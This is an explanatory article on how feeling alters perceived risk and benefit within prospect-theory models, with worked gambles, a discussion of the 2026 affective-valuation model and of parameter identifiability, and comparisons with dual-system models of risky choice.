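# How feeling changes perceived risk and benefit in prospect-theory models

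## The affect heuristic and prospect theory

People who like a technology tend to rate its risks as low and its benefits as high, and people who dislike it tend to do the reverse. Psychologists who study risk perception attribute much of this pattern to the affect heuristic, which is judging how risky or beneficial something is by how one feels about it. Prospect theory, which comes from research on gambles, is the standard descriptive model of risky choice. It aims to predict which gambles people will take rather than which ones they should. Allred, Richardson and colleagues combine the two ideas in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (2026) by letting feeling alter the values that prospect theory gives to outcomes.

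### Affect and the affect heuristic

Affect is a feeling that something is good or bad, whether or not it amounts to a full emotion. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and distinguish it from visceral fear. It arises quickly, and a person may not notice it. The word covers both a person's state and a quality the person attaches to an object, which usually occur together. For example, someone who reads "nuclear power" may feel slightly uneasy and also think of nuclear power as bad.

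*The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes integral affect, which is caused by the thing being judged, from incidental affect, which has another source but is present during the judgement. When a resident fills in a questionnaire about a proposed reactor, unease about the reactor is integral, while a good mood left over from a walk in the sun is incidental. The resident may mistake that mood for a reaction to the reactor and answer more favourably. People are especially likely to make this mistake with moods, because moods are mild and not about anything in particular. Emotions are stronger and have an object, so people more often know what caused them and can discount them.

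The affect heuristic, as first described, relies on integral affect. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that people's mental images of objects and events carry positive and negative tags, which form a pool that people consult when making a judgement. Because this takes less effort than listing pros and cons or searching memory for relevant cases, the researchers expect people to rely on it most when the judgement is complex or when time and attention are short, though they do not claim that affect is the only influence.

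Nuclear power is a standard example of the affect heuristic. Suppose someone reads that nuclear power can supply almost unlimited electricity without imported oil. The text does not mention accidents or waste. According to the affect account, it makes the reader like nuclear power more, and the reader relies on that feeling when asked about risk and so rates the risk lower. Similarly, news that the risk is high makes the reader like nuclear power less and rate its benefits lower. In both cases, the information changes the reader's feeling, which then changes a judgement on which the information has no logical bearing. The idea is testable because a reader who judged risk and benefit separately would leave the second rating unchanged.

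### How the idea came out of risk-perception research

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and others published a study of how people perceive a range of hazards, and two of its results later informed work on the affect heuristic. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007) describe one of them in *The affect heuristic*, a chapter first published in 2002. The dread a hazard evoked was closely related to how risky people thought it was and how strictly they wanted it regulated. For example, activities that people associate with cancer seemed riskier to them than activities they associate with accidents.

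The other result was that the more beneficial people thought a hazard was, the less risky they thought it was, a pattern called the inverse risk-benefit relationship. Respondents rated smoking, alcohol and food additives high in risk and fairly low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays high in benefit and fairly low in risk. This is odd because the risk and benefit of an activity are usually quite different things. The benefit of roller-blading is an enjoyable afternoon and the risk is a collision with a car, and there is no obvious reason why people who see less benefit in it should also see more risk.

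Finucane and colleagues add that if risk and benefit are correlated in the world, the correlation should be positive. Very useful activities may be safe or dangerous, but useless and dangerous ones tend not to survive because societies ban them. This is a hypothesis they did not measure, and cigarettes seem to be a counterexample. Still, the argument requires only that actual risk and benefit be less negatively correlated than people's ratings of them.

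The inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit was first tied to feeling in 1994. Ali Alhakami and Slovic had people rate activities, such as the use of pesticides, on scales like good/bad and nice/awful, and found that the relationship was linked to the strength of these evaluations. This suggested that judgements of risk and benefit have a common source. The psychologist Robert Zajonc had argued in 1980 that affective reactions are often people's first reactions and that they steer later thinking. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had described patients whose brain damage dulled their feelings but left their memory and logic intact, and who then made ruinous decisions. Slovic's group combined these ideas and chose the word "heuristic" to place affect beside the mental shortcuts that Tversky and Kahneman had made famous, such as judging how probable an event is by how easily examples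 come to mind.

### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky also developed prospect theory, as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible final state of wealth by its probability and adding the results. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people value gains and losses instead of final wealth, and multiply these values by decision weights instead of probabilities.

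Prospect theory defines gains and losses relative to a reference point, which is usually what the person has now, though the wording of a problem can move it. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people to imagine that they had just received 1,000, then offered them either a further 500 for certain or an even chance of a further 1,000. Of these, 84% took the certain 500. Another 68 people were told to imagine that they had received 2,000, and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. Of these, 69% gambled. Both problems lead to the same final wealth, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but people ignored the initial bonus and responded to the gain or the loss.

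The value function turns each gain or loss into subjective value. It has two properties. The first is diminishing sensitivity: the step from a gain of 100 to a gain of 200 feels larger than the step from 1,100 to 1,200, and the same goes for losses. The second is loss aversion: a loss counts for more than an equal gain. The 1979 paper drew the curve without fitting an equation to it. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, supplied one:

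v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and β set the degree of diminishing sensitivity. With an exponent of 1, the function is a straight line, and lower exponents bend it more. The multiplier λ sets the degree of loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman chose power functions because, in their data, multiplying all the stakes in a gamble by some number multiplied its cash value by roughly the same number, as power functions imply.

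Probability weighting is the other half of the theory. People respond strongly when a chance moves from 0 to 10% or from 90% to certainty, and weakly when it moves from 30% to 40%. Tversky and Kahneman described this with a curve that has one parameter for gains, γ, and one for losses, δ:

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

A decision weight is not a belief. A person may know perfectly well that a coin lands heads half the time and still give heads a weight below one half when choosing. Where a gamble has several possible gains, the 1992 version works on cumulative probabilities: the weight of a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. With equal one-in-six chances of winning 2, 4 or 6, the weight on 4 is therefore w⁺(1/3) − w⁺(1/6). Losses work the same way, counting from the worst outcome.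 This repaired a fault in the original theory, which could rank a gamble above another that was better in every respect. For a gamble with one gain and one loss the complication drops out, and the total is

V = w⁺(p) · v(gain) + w⁻(q) · v(loss)

where p and q are the chances of the gain and the loss.

Tversky and Kahneman estimated the standard parameters from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions. On a typical trial, a computer displayed a gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. These choices were used to estimate the gamble's cash value. Tversky and Kahneman then fitted the equations to each student separately and reported the medians: α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these parameters, a gain of 100 has a value of 57.5 and a gain of 200 has a value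 of 105.9, a little less than double. A 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.13, and a 95% chance gets 0.79. Tversky and Kahneman put more trust in the shapes of the curves than in the estimates, since a test of the parameters is also a test of the particular formulas.

Later estimates of loss aversion are somewhat lower. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% interval from 1.820 to 2.102. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two reviews with even lower estimates. A review of 33 studies of consumer brand choice gave estimates of 1.49 and 1.73 from two models, and a review of 17 studies of gambles with gains and losses gave an estimate of 1.31.

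### One gamble in full

A coin toss that pays 100 on heads and loses 50 on tails earns 25 on average, so anyone who goes by expected value accepts it. Prospect theory with the 1992 parameters predicts that people will reject it.

| Outcome | Probability | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 100 | 0.5 | 0.421 | 100^0.88 = 57.5 | 24.2 |
| Loss of 50 | 0.5 | 0.454 | −2.25 × 50^0.88 = −70.4 | −31.9 |
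| Total | | | | −7.7 |

The person refuses the gamble because its value of −7.7 is lower than the value of doing nothing, which is zero. The main reason is λ. Without it, the loss of 50 would have a value of only −31.3, and the gamble would look attractive. The two weights add up to 0.875 rather than 1, which the theory allows because gains and losses have separate weighting curves.

The gamble is a useful baseline partly because a modest change in any of its terms can change the decision. With Brown and colleagues' λ of 1.955 and everything else unchanged, the total rises to −3.5, and the person still refuses. The sign flips at a λ of about 1.71, and at 1.31 the total is +5.6 and the person accepts. Changing λ alone is a rough test, since each estimate of λ depends on the curves that the researchers fitted along with it. Tversky and Kahneman also asked their 25 students directly how large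 a gain would make up for an even chance of losing 50, and the median answer was 101. By that measure the coin toss is almost exactly at the point of indifference, whereas the median parameters imply that the gain would have to be about 137.

### Where the two theories fail to meet

That calculation has no term for feeling. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) offered the contrast between the aggravation of losing money and the pleasure of gaining it as a reason for loss aversion, but in the equation v depends only on the size of the gain or loss. Marks and Vollberg (2026) point out in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that the original value function was derived from people's choices, not from reports of how the outcomes felt. Jason Collins's online notes *Prospect theory* describe the theory as an "as if" model, in which people choose as though they had done the sums, whatever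 goes on in their heads. Two people who face the same amounts at the same odds can still differ in their λ or their α. The theory doesn't explain why they differ, or why one person's parameters might shift when that person comes to like or dislike the thing at stake.

In at least one case, which Tversky helped find, prospect theory's equation and the affect account make opposite predictions. He and Slovic returned to some old puzzles about gambles in 1984 and went on to study a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9 and otherwise nothing. People rated its attractiveness at an average of 9.4 on a 20-point scale. When the other 29 chances carried a loss of five cents, the average rose to 14.9. Slovic's group later offered 96 students a choice between $2 for certain and one version of the bet. A third of those offered the bet without the loss took it, compared with 61% of those offered the bet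 with the loss.

In prospect theory, adding a loss to a bet can only lower its total value. With the 1992 parameters, the bet is worth 1.78 without the loss and 1.67 with it, both below the 1.84 of a certain $2. Slovic and colleagues use affect to explain why the loss nevertheless makes the bet more attractive. In their account, $9 alone is hard to judge as good or bad, but $9 against five cents is clearly a good ratio, and this clear good feeling carries more weight in the judgement than the vague feeling about $9 alone. They acknowledge that the result would also fit another theory, in which people compare a gamble with others of its kind.

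The affect heuristic has the opposite shortcoming, because it gives the direction of each change but not its size. It is set out in words and in diagrams, with arrows running from affect to perceived risk and perceived benefit. Finucane and colleagues acknowledged that, in theories where people combine good and bad feelings by some rapid "affective algebra", the operations and rules "remain to be discovered", and their own account supplied none. It gives no figure for how far a person's estimate of the risk of nuclear power should fall when they come to like it a little more, and no rule for turning ratings of risk and benefit into a decision to support or oppose a reactor.

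## A model in which affect changes the values of gains and losses

Allred and colleagues built their model to explain why people believe, act on and pass on false information. Their typical decision-maker is someone reading a dubious headline or a pilot hearing a false heading over the radio. The part of the model that deals with values is more general, and they base it on the affect heuristic. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems* that feeling should affect choice because it changes how people evaluate risks and benefits, and people choose actions by those evaluations. The 2026 model turns this argument into a series of calculations.

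### From evidence to the value of an action

The calculation starts with the hypotheses, H, that a person is considering, such as "this story is true" and "this story is false". The person gives each one a prior probability and then meets some evidence, y. Bayes' rule supplies the updated probabilities:

p(H | y) ∝ p(y | H) · p(H)

The new probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a reader thinks a story is as likely to be true as false, and then notices that it cites no source. If missing sources are four times as common in false stories as in true ones, the probability that the story is true falls from 50% to 20%.

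Allred and colleagues also assume that attention is limited at this step. People may devote more of their cognitive resources to some hypotheses than to others, and the evidence then seems to favour the hypotheses that get more. If the slider on a survey starts at a particular rating, for example, a respondent may concentrate on that rating and choose an answer close to it. Credibility also affects this step. When a person dismisses a source as not credible, they treat its evidence as equally likely under every hypothesis, so the probabilities don't change.

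The person then has to turn beliefs about the world into probabilities of outcomes, p(O | y), for each possible action. Outside the laboratory, this can take some imagination. The simulations simplify this step by assuming that if someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a statement deserves the top rating of 6, the chance that "6" is the correct answer is also 80%.

Finally, cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, gives each action A a value:

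V_A = Σ π⁺ · v(O) over the gains + Σ π⁻ · v(O) over the losses

The π terms are the decision weights. Allred and colleagues keep Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters throughout. The sum over gains is the benefit appraisal, and the sum over losses, a negative number, is the risk appraisal. A person choosing between separate actions, such as sharing a story or keeping it to oneself, takes the one with the higher total.

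In this model, a person's feelings and goals change O before the value function is applied, which Allred and colleagues call affective valuation. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, O was an amount of money printed in the problem, and only the value function made it subjective. Affective valuation doesn't change the outcome probabilities or the decision weights. Two neighbours could therefore agree on the chance of a reactor accident, and have the same λ and α, but still disagree about the reactor because they differ in how much the accident and the electricity matter to them.

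### What the model leaves open

The paper has no formula that turns a measured feeling into a value. If a resident rates a reactor at 7 out of 10 for pleasantness, nothing in the methods section determines how far to raise the value of its electricity or lower the cost of an accident. Only one equation comes after the formula for V_A, and it concerns choice. It makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βV_A), where β sets how consistently a person picks the action with the highest value. (This β has nothing to do with the exponent for losses in the value function.)

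Anyone applying the model therefore has to decide whether feeling multiplies outcomes, adds a fixed amount to each, or changes λ instead. As precedent, Allred and colleagues cite work including Schulreich and colleagues' experiments, in which fear increased loss aversion. A higher λ raises the perceived risk but doesn't change the perceived benefit, so it accounts for only half of the affect heuristic.

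The model also treats affect as a single end product. Allred and colleagues list this as a limitation, since affect varies in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is), arousal (how intense or activating it is) and the specific emotion involved. They leave the difference between integral and incidental affect to future work. Goals and feelings also change O in the same way. One resident may value a reactor because it would employ her brother, and another because he likes how it looks. If both reasons add the same amount to the reactor's benefits, the equation cannot distinguish them.

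### An illustration with two multipliers

A simple way to fill the gap is to give gains one multiplier and losses another. The formula below is an illustration of how the model could work and does not come from Allred and colleagues:

V = w⁺(p) · v(m₊ · gain) + w⁻(q) · v(m₋ · loss)

When the person feels neutral, both multipliers are 1 and the formula is ordinary prospect theory. Liking raises m₊ and lowers m₋, and dislike does the reverse. The model applies the multipliers before the value function because Allred and colleagues place affect there. With a power function, the position hardly matters, since multiplying a gain by 1.2 beforehand has the same effect as multiplying its value by 1.17 afterwards.

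The coin toss that pays 100 or loses 50, which prospect theory values at −7.7, could represent a small investment in a company. An investor who likes the company might have multipliers of 1.2 for gains and 0.8 for losses, and so treat the gain as 120 and the loss as 40. An investor who dislikes it might have multipliers of 0.8 for gains and 1.2 for losses, and so treat the gain as 80 and the loss as 60.

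| Feeling | m₊ | m₋ | Benefit appraisal | Risk appraisal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 24.2 | −31.9 | −7.7 |
| Liking | 1.2 | 0.8 | 28.4 | −26.2 | +2.2 |
| Dislike | 0.8 | 1.2 | 19.9 | −37.5 | −17.6 |

All three investors face the same amounts at the same odds, but only the one who likes the company accepts. The table also reproduces the inverse risk-benefit relationship.

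The same thing can happen across activities even when larger gains actually come with larger losses. Suppose someone dislikes an investment with a potential gain of 100 and loss of 50, and likes another with a potential gain of 120 and loss of 60. With the multipliers applied, the liked investment's gain counts as 144 and the disliked one's as 80, while their losses count as 48 and 60. The liked investment now seems both more beneficial and less risky. With these multipliers, the order of the losses reverses only when the larger loss is less than 1.5 times the smaller.

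The inverse relationship follows from the assumption that liking pushes the two multipliers in opposite directions. The illustration therefore shows that the model can accommodate the pattern, but it is not evidence for the model. A feeling could also raise both multipliers. Someone excited by an investment might care more about both winning and losing. If both multipliers were 1.2, both appraisals would grow by 17%, and the total would go from −7.7 to −9.1, so the person would still refuse. People who felt more strongly would then see more benefit and more risk, which is a positive relationship. This is one reason it matters that the model doesn't separate valence from arousal.

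The figures of 1.2 and 0.8 are arbitrary too. A change of about 16% in each direction is enough to bring this coin toss to break-even, which reflects how close the gamble already was more than how strongly feeling affects value.

### Why choices alone cannot identify the effect

Now suppose that a researcher knows only which coin tosses a person accepts and which they refuse. Under the formula above, the person accepts when

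w⁺(p) · (m₊ · gain)^0.88 > λ · w⁻(q) · (m₋ · loss)^0.88

Dividing both sides by m₊^0.88 collects the two multipliers and λ into a single number:

λ · (m₋ / m₊)^0.88

Two people with the same combined number will accept and refuse exactly the same gambles of this kind, so a researcher can infer only the ratio of the multipliers from their choices, and only if λ is already known. For example, multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, 1.5 and 1, and 3 and 2 all have a ratio of 1.5 and give a combined number of 1.57. A person who feels nothing about the company but is less loss-averse than the 1992 median can also have a combined number of 1.57.

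In the worked example, the gamble breaks even if m₊ is about 1.37 times m₋. It also breaks even if both multipliers are 1 and λ is lowered to about 1.7. The second change leaves the benefit appraisal at 24.2 and shrinks only the risk appraisal, but a record of acceptances and refusals would look the same either way.

When choices are noisy, multipliers of 3 and 2 should make a person choose more consistently than multipliers of 1.5 and 1, because they make every total larger. A higher β has the same effect, so consistency alone does not distinguish the two pairs. Marks and Vollberg have the same problem with λ. In a choice between two losses, a higher λ makes both options worse by the same proportion, and a higher consistency parameter would change people's choices in exactly the same way. *Efficient value synthesis in the orbitofrontal cortex explains how loss aversion adapts* avoids the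 noise problem by defining loss aversion as the logarithm of the ratio of loss sensitivity to gain sensitivity. That ratio is stable, but it does not give the size of either sensitivity.

That study also shows how easily the ratio can change for reasons with no obvious connection to liking. Its index averaged 0.41 among people who saw gambles from a wide range of amounts and 0.037 among people who saw a narrow range, so losses counted for about 1.5 times as much as gains in the first group and about 1.04 times as much in the second. These ratios differ by a factor of 1.45, close to the factor of 1.43 in the illustration, where liking lowers the combined number from 2.25 to 1.57. A change in the range of gambles on offer can therefore appear as large, in people's choices, as a substantial change in feeling.

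A general reluctance to gamble is also hard to distinguish from loss aversion. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2021), in *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, point out that someone who turns down an even chance of winning $20 or losing $10 may be loss-averse, or may refuse any gamble with a possible loss, whatever the amounts. When they tried to recover both λ and this general reluctance from simulated choices, the two estimates were highly correlated and neither was reliable. They also split a large set of real choices randomly in half and estimated each person's λ from each half. Someone ranked in the middle on one half could be among the most or least loss-averse on the other. They conclude that estimating λ from choices like these is futile. *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* summarises earlier work in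 which λ was also hard to recover and hard to separate from the exponent for losses.

If a researcher puts people in a good mood, or gives them reasons to like a company, and they then accept more gambles, the increase could come from a larger m₊, a smaller m₋, a lower λ or a greater general willingness to say yes. This is a problem for a theory that explains the effects of feeling by shifts in λ or in m₋/m₊.

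Choices between a gain from the liked company and ordinary cash are more informative. If an investor would give up a certain gain of 100 from the company only for 120 or more in cash, then m₊ must be 1.2, because v(1.2 × 100) equals v(120). This works only if the investor's feelings don't change the value of the cash, since a multiplier applied to both amounts would cancel out.

A more direct test is to have people rate risks and benefits separately. If liking works through both multipliers, people who come to like something should rate its benefits higher and its risks lower. If they have only become less loss-averse, their benefit ratings should not change. If they have only become more willing to say yes, neither rating should change.

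In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study of perceived hazards online with 83 people. Some participants rated the benefits to society of 30 activities and technologies, such as swimming, and were told to ignore the risks. The others rated the risks and ignored the benefits. Each person in the benefit group ranked the items, gave the least beneficial one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a score of 20 meant twice as beneficial. The risk group followed a similar procedure. Because no one made both sets of ratings, no one could adjust one set to be consistent with the other.

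To estimate the multipliers, a researcher would also have to compare people who like an activity with people who dislike it, within each of the two groups. Proportional scores suit this because a multiplier is a proportion. The starting item, which is scored 10, is a weak point because if people's feelings also change how they see it, every other score changes too.

### What a risk rating measures

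All of this assumes that people who rate a risk are reporting something like the model's risk appraisal. That appraisal combines the probability and size of each loss with λ, and a person asked "how risky is this?" may not combine them in the same way.

λ is the easiest part to question. Fox-Glassman and Weber describe a standard alternative to prospect theory in which a person's willingness to take a risk is

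RT = PB − b · PR

where PB is the perceived benefit, PR is the perceived risk and b is the person's attitude to risk. Here the extra weight on the downside sits outside perceived risk. In prospect theory λ sits inside the risk appraisal. If people's ratings work like PR, a change in λ would alter their choices and leave both of their ratings untouched. The benefit rating is therefore the more useful of the two for testing affective valuation, because a change in λ cannot explain a change in it on either reading.

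A person rating a risk might also mean only the probability of harm. Sjoberg (1999), in *Consequences of perceived risk*, reports two surveys that support this reading. Risk ratings mostly followed the probability of harm, and some people rated trivial risks as highly as fatal ones, such as catching a cold as highly as getting AIDS. How much people wanted a risk reduced depended instead on how severe the harm would be. Slovic (1999) objects in a reply, *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?*, that an extensive literature shows both probability and severity influence what people do to protect themselves.

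The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. People ordinarily use "the risk of catching a cold" to mean a chance, but "how risky is nuclear power?" seems to call for an overall judgment. Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants considered the risk of dying, which fixes the severity, so they mainly had to judge how often death occurs.

More recent questionnaires separate these components. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, used a scale with questions about affect (such as worry), severity, exposure (how likely the hazard is to occur) and susceptibility (how likely it is to do harm if it occurs). The scale also had one general question about how risky the hazard is. In the studies that developed the scale, affect and severity predicted the general answer for every type of hazard, while exposure and susceptibility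 predicted it more weakly and less consistently. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that "risk" means only probability.

In the 2026 model, affect changes the values of outcomes but not their probabilities. If a resident comes to like a reactor, she should rate an accident as less bad, but her estimate of its likelihood should not change. If that estimate fell, it would mean the feeling had changed her beliefs. In their 2025 review, Allred and colleagues describe a rival model that works in roughly this way. It extends ACT-R, a computer model of memory and thought, so that affect changes which memories a person retrieves. A resident who liked reactors might then recall fewer accidents and so believe they are rare. Attending to some hypotheses more than others could produce a similar result in the 2026 model, but its equations do not connect affect to attention.

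Asking about each component separately can change the answers. Meier and Song varied the order of the questions for 1,352 people and found that answers to the general question moved towards the specific answers when the specific questions came first. Answers about affect and severity moved towards the answers about probability when the probability questions came first. A test of affective valuation would need to randomise the order, because an earlier question about probability could shift the severity ratings in which the model predicts an effect. Probability answers stayed much the same when questions about worry and severity came first, which is mildly encouraging for the model, but answering a question about a feeling is a much weaker intervention than changing the feeling.

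### Two simulations of affective valuation

Allred and colleagues simulate affective valuation twice, and neither simulation produces ratings of risk and benefit. In the one they present as a model of the affect heuristic, a person rates how truthful a statement is from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). Normally, a correct answer has the same value whichever of the six it is. When they give extra value to a correct answer of 1, the rating moves towards 1, even though the person's belief about the statement has not changed.

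As a simplified example that leaves out the value function and probability weighting, suppose a person thinks the chances that the correct answer is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 are 10%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 25% and 25%. On rating scales, the model averages the scale points, weighted by the value of choosing each, which gives 4.1 here. If being right about a 1 is worth three times as much as being right about anything else, perhaps because the person hates being fooled, the average falls to 3.6. Anyone who saw only the rating would conclude that the person had become more sceptical, even though the probabilities had not changed. Allred and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure belief should make sure that no answer carries its own reward or penalty.

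The other simulation concerns people who share a story they have correctly judged to be false. The 2025 review cites a study that put such sharing at 16%, and notes that older adults share more false stories than younger adults, even though they are better at spotting them. Allred and colleagues suggest that older people use social media mainly to keep in touch, so the pleasure or usefulness of contact can outweigh their concern about accuracy.

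In the model, keeping quiet has a value of zero. Allred and colleagues give no payoffs for sharing, so the payoffs here are invented: sharing a true story is worth 10 and sharing a false one is worth −10. As in the earlier example, the reader believes the story has a 20% chance of being true. The 1992 curves turn the 20% chance of a gain into a weight of 0.26 and the 80% chance of a loss into a weight of 0.67. Social engagement then adds a fixed amount to both outcomes, because friends may reply whether or not the story is true.

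| Value of engagement | Payoff if true | Payoff if false | Benefit appraisal | Risk appraisal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | 2.0 | −11.4 | −9.4 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 | 2.8 | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| 8 | 18 | −2 | 3.3 | −2.8 | +0.5 |

A reader who places no value on engagement stays silent. Once that value rises above about 7.6, the reader shares the story while still believing it is probably false, as in the case where the value is 8. Allred and colleagues write that a positive value for engagement is enough "no matter how small", but this is true only if that value is what remains after subtracting the harm of spreading a falsehood. In the table, that harm has not yet been subtracted from the engagement value, and a value of 5 is too small to outweigh it.

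They also simulate a reader who shares the story by mistake. This reader's attention is skewed towards the possibility that the story is true, and the payoffs are the original ones. If the skew leads the reader to put the chance of truth at 80% instead of 20%, the total for sharing is +0.2 and the reader shares. Both readers make the same choice, so, as with coin tosses, the choice alone cannot show which of them was deceived. That would take a separate question about whether the story is true.

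The sharing simulation is a plausible account of how people can act against their own judgement of the facts, but it is weaker as an account of affect. The simulation changes the value of social contact, which is a goal. Someone with no particular feeling about the story or its subject would behave in the same way, and the same payoffs could be specified without the affect heuristic.

### What the reported fit tests

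The paper's abstract reports an R² of 0.86 against experimental data, meaning the model accounts for 86% of the variation in the ratings it was fitted to. Those ratings concern the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after it is repeated.

The data come from Hassan and Barber (2021), *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*. They showed people obscure but accurate trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and a week later asked them to rate the truth of those statements and of new ones from 1 to 6. In an experiment with 51 people, new statements averaged 3.76, statements seen once averaged 4.27, and statements seen nine times averaged 4.69. The first exposure raised the average rating by 0.51, and the next eight together raised it by only 0.42. Ratings flattened in the same way in a second experiment with 57 people and up to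 27 exposures.

Allred and colleagues reproduce the curve by assuming that people read each statement with a slight bias towards believing it, and that the resulting belief becomes the prior for the next exposure. If each exposure made "true" 1.5 times as likely relative to "false", a person who started at 50% would go to 60%, then 69%, then 77%, in ever smaller steps. Their version with the softmax choice rule fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.89, but has one extra parameter. Each of Hassan and Barber's experiments yields only five or six average ratings, so many other curves that rise and then level off would also fit well.

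The fit tests the belief stage, because the simulation works through biased evidence and does not use affective valuation. Feeling may have played some part, since people also tend to like things more after repeated exposure, but Hassan and Barber did not measure how people felt about the statements. For the two simulations that do use affective valuation, Allred and colleagues chose values that would produce the behaviour and did not compare the results with data.

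## Other equations that include feeling

In the multiplier illustration and in the 2026 model behind it, feeling alters the inputs to a single total, and the person acts on that total. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their judgement of it. Many people are very afraid of plane crashes, which they know are unlikely, and hardly afraid of car accidents, which are more likely. People with phobias typically know that they have little to fear. In such cases people often act on the feeling rather than on their judgement. A model with one total has trouble representing these cases because it contains no separate judgement for the feeling to override.

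Loewenstein and colleagues distinguish anticipated emotions, which a person expects to feel later, from anticipatory emotions, which the person feels while deciding. Regret at a lost bet is an anticipated emotion, and a theory of choice can treat it as one more consequence to weigh by its probability. Alice Isen and her colleagues used this reasoning to explain why people who had just received a small bag of candy were more optimistic about winning a lottery but less willing to gamble. Losing would supposedly spoil their good mood. Dread at the moment of choice is an anticipatory emotion, and most theories of risky choice left it out.

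Dread can differ from a person's assessment of a risk because the two respond to different things. An imminent danger is more frightening than an equally likely and severe danger a year away. Feelings also respond to probabilities and outcomes differently than assessments do. The affect heuristic allows for such conflicts but mostly treats feeling as information that helps people evaluate their options. *Risk as Feelings* adds that emotion can make people act against their own view of what is best, as when a driver slams on the brakes on ice.

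*The Wisdom of Model Crowds* (He, Analytis and Bhatia, 2021) compared 58 models of risky choice but left the argument out because it was qualitative and had no equation. Four other proposals include feeling in an equation, but only two of them keep a separate assessment that feeling can contradict.

### Averaging the feelings and calculating the odds

Kanchan Mukherjee's dual-system model of 2010 gives each gamble an affective value and a deliberative value, and adds them:

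V = g · (1/n) Σ v(xᵢ) + (1 − g) · k · Σ pᵢxᵢ

Here the xᵢ are the outcomes, the pᵢ are their probabilities and n is the number of outcomes. The affective term averages how the outcomes feel, using a curve v like prospect theory's value function, and contains no probabilities. The deliberative term is the expected value, which k converts into the same units. The weight g, between 0 and 1, sets how much the person relies on feeling.

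With the 1992 value function and k set to 1, the coin toss that pays 100 or loses 50 has an affective term of −6.4, the average of 57.5 and −70.4. Its expected value is 25. Someone who gives the two equal weight values the bet at +9.3 and accepts it. The person refuses only if g, the weight on the affective term, is above about 0.80, and can do so while knowing that the bet is favourable. That threshold depends on k, which nobody can observe directly. With k at 0.5, it falls to 0.66.

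We can distinguish this model from one that only rescales gains and losses by varying the odds. Suppose people state the least cash they would accept instead of a chance to win 100.

| Model | 1% chance of 100 | 99% chance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee, g = 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Mukherjee, g = 0.5 | 17 | 80 |
| Mukherjee, g = 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Prospect theory, 1992 parameters | 4 | 90 |

Someone who went purely by feeling would ask for 45 in both cases. If the prize came from a company the person liked, a multiplier of 1.2 on the prize would raise both prospect-theory prices by 20%, and the second would still be about 24 times the first. Mukherjee's model predicts that the ratio shrinks as people rely more on feeling. A follow-up, *Thinking styles and risky decision‐making* (Mukherjee, 2011), found that people's thinking styles help predict their risky choices, which fits the idea that g varies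 from person to person.

Because its affective average ignores probabilities, Mukherjee's model can rank a gamble above another that is better in every respect, as Schneider (2018) points out in *A Dual System Model of Risk and Time Preferences*. Tversky and Kahneman removed the same fault from prospect theory in 1992. For example, a 90% chance of 100 is plainly better than a gamble with a 45% chance of 100 and a 45% chance of 99. But the second gamble has two pleasant outcomes out of three, while the first has one out of two, so the second has the higher affective average, 38.2 against 28.8. With g at 0.5, the model values the worse gamble at 63.9 and the better one at 59.4.

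Schneider's own model avoids this by giving the intuitive system a version of prospect theory's cumulative weights:

V = (1 − θ) · V₁ + θ · V₂

V₁ is the value from intuition and feeling, V₂ is the value from calculation, and θ is the weight on calculation. If V₁ is the prospect-theory total of −7.7 and V₂ is the expected value of 25, the person accepts the coin toss when θ exceeds 0.24. Affect has a less distinctive role here, because V₁ on its own is a standard model of choice that Schneider assigns to the intuitive system.

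The sum still predicts something that rescaling cannot. Schneider describes people who prefer a 1% chance of $100 to a certain $1, but prefer a certain $100 to a 1% chance of $10,000. With a power value function, prospect theory cannot produce this switch, because multiplying every amount by 100 multiplies both options' values by the same number. Constant multipliers on gains and losses don't help. In Schneider's model, V₂ grows faster than V₁ as the stakes rise, so calculation gains influence and the long shot loses its appeal. (The two options in this example have equal expected values, so V₂ must also be slightly risk-averse.)

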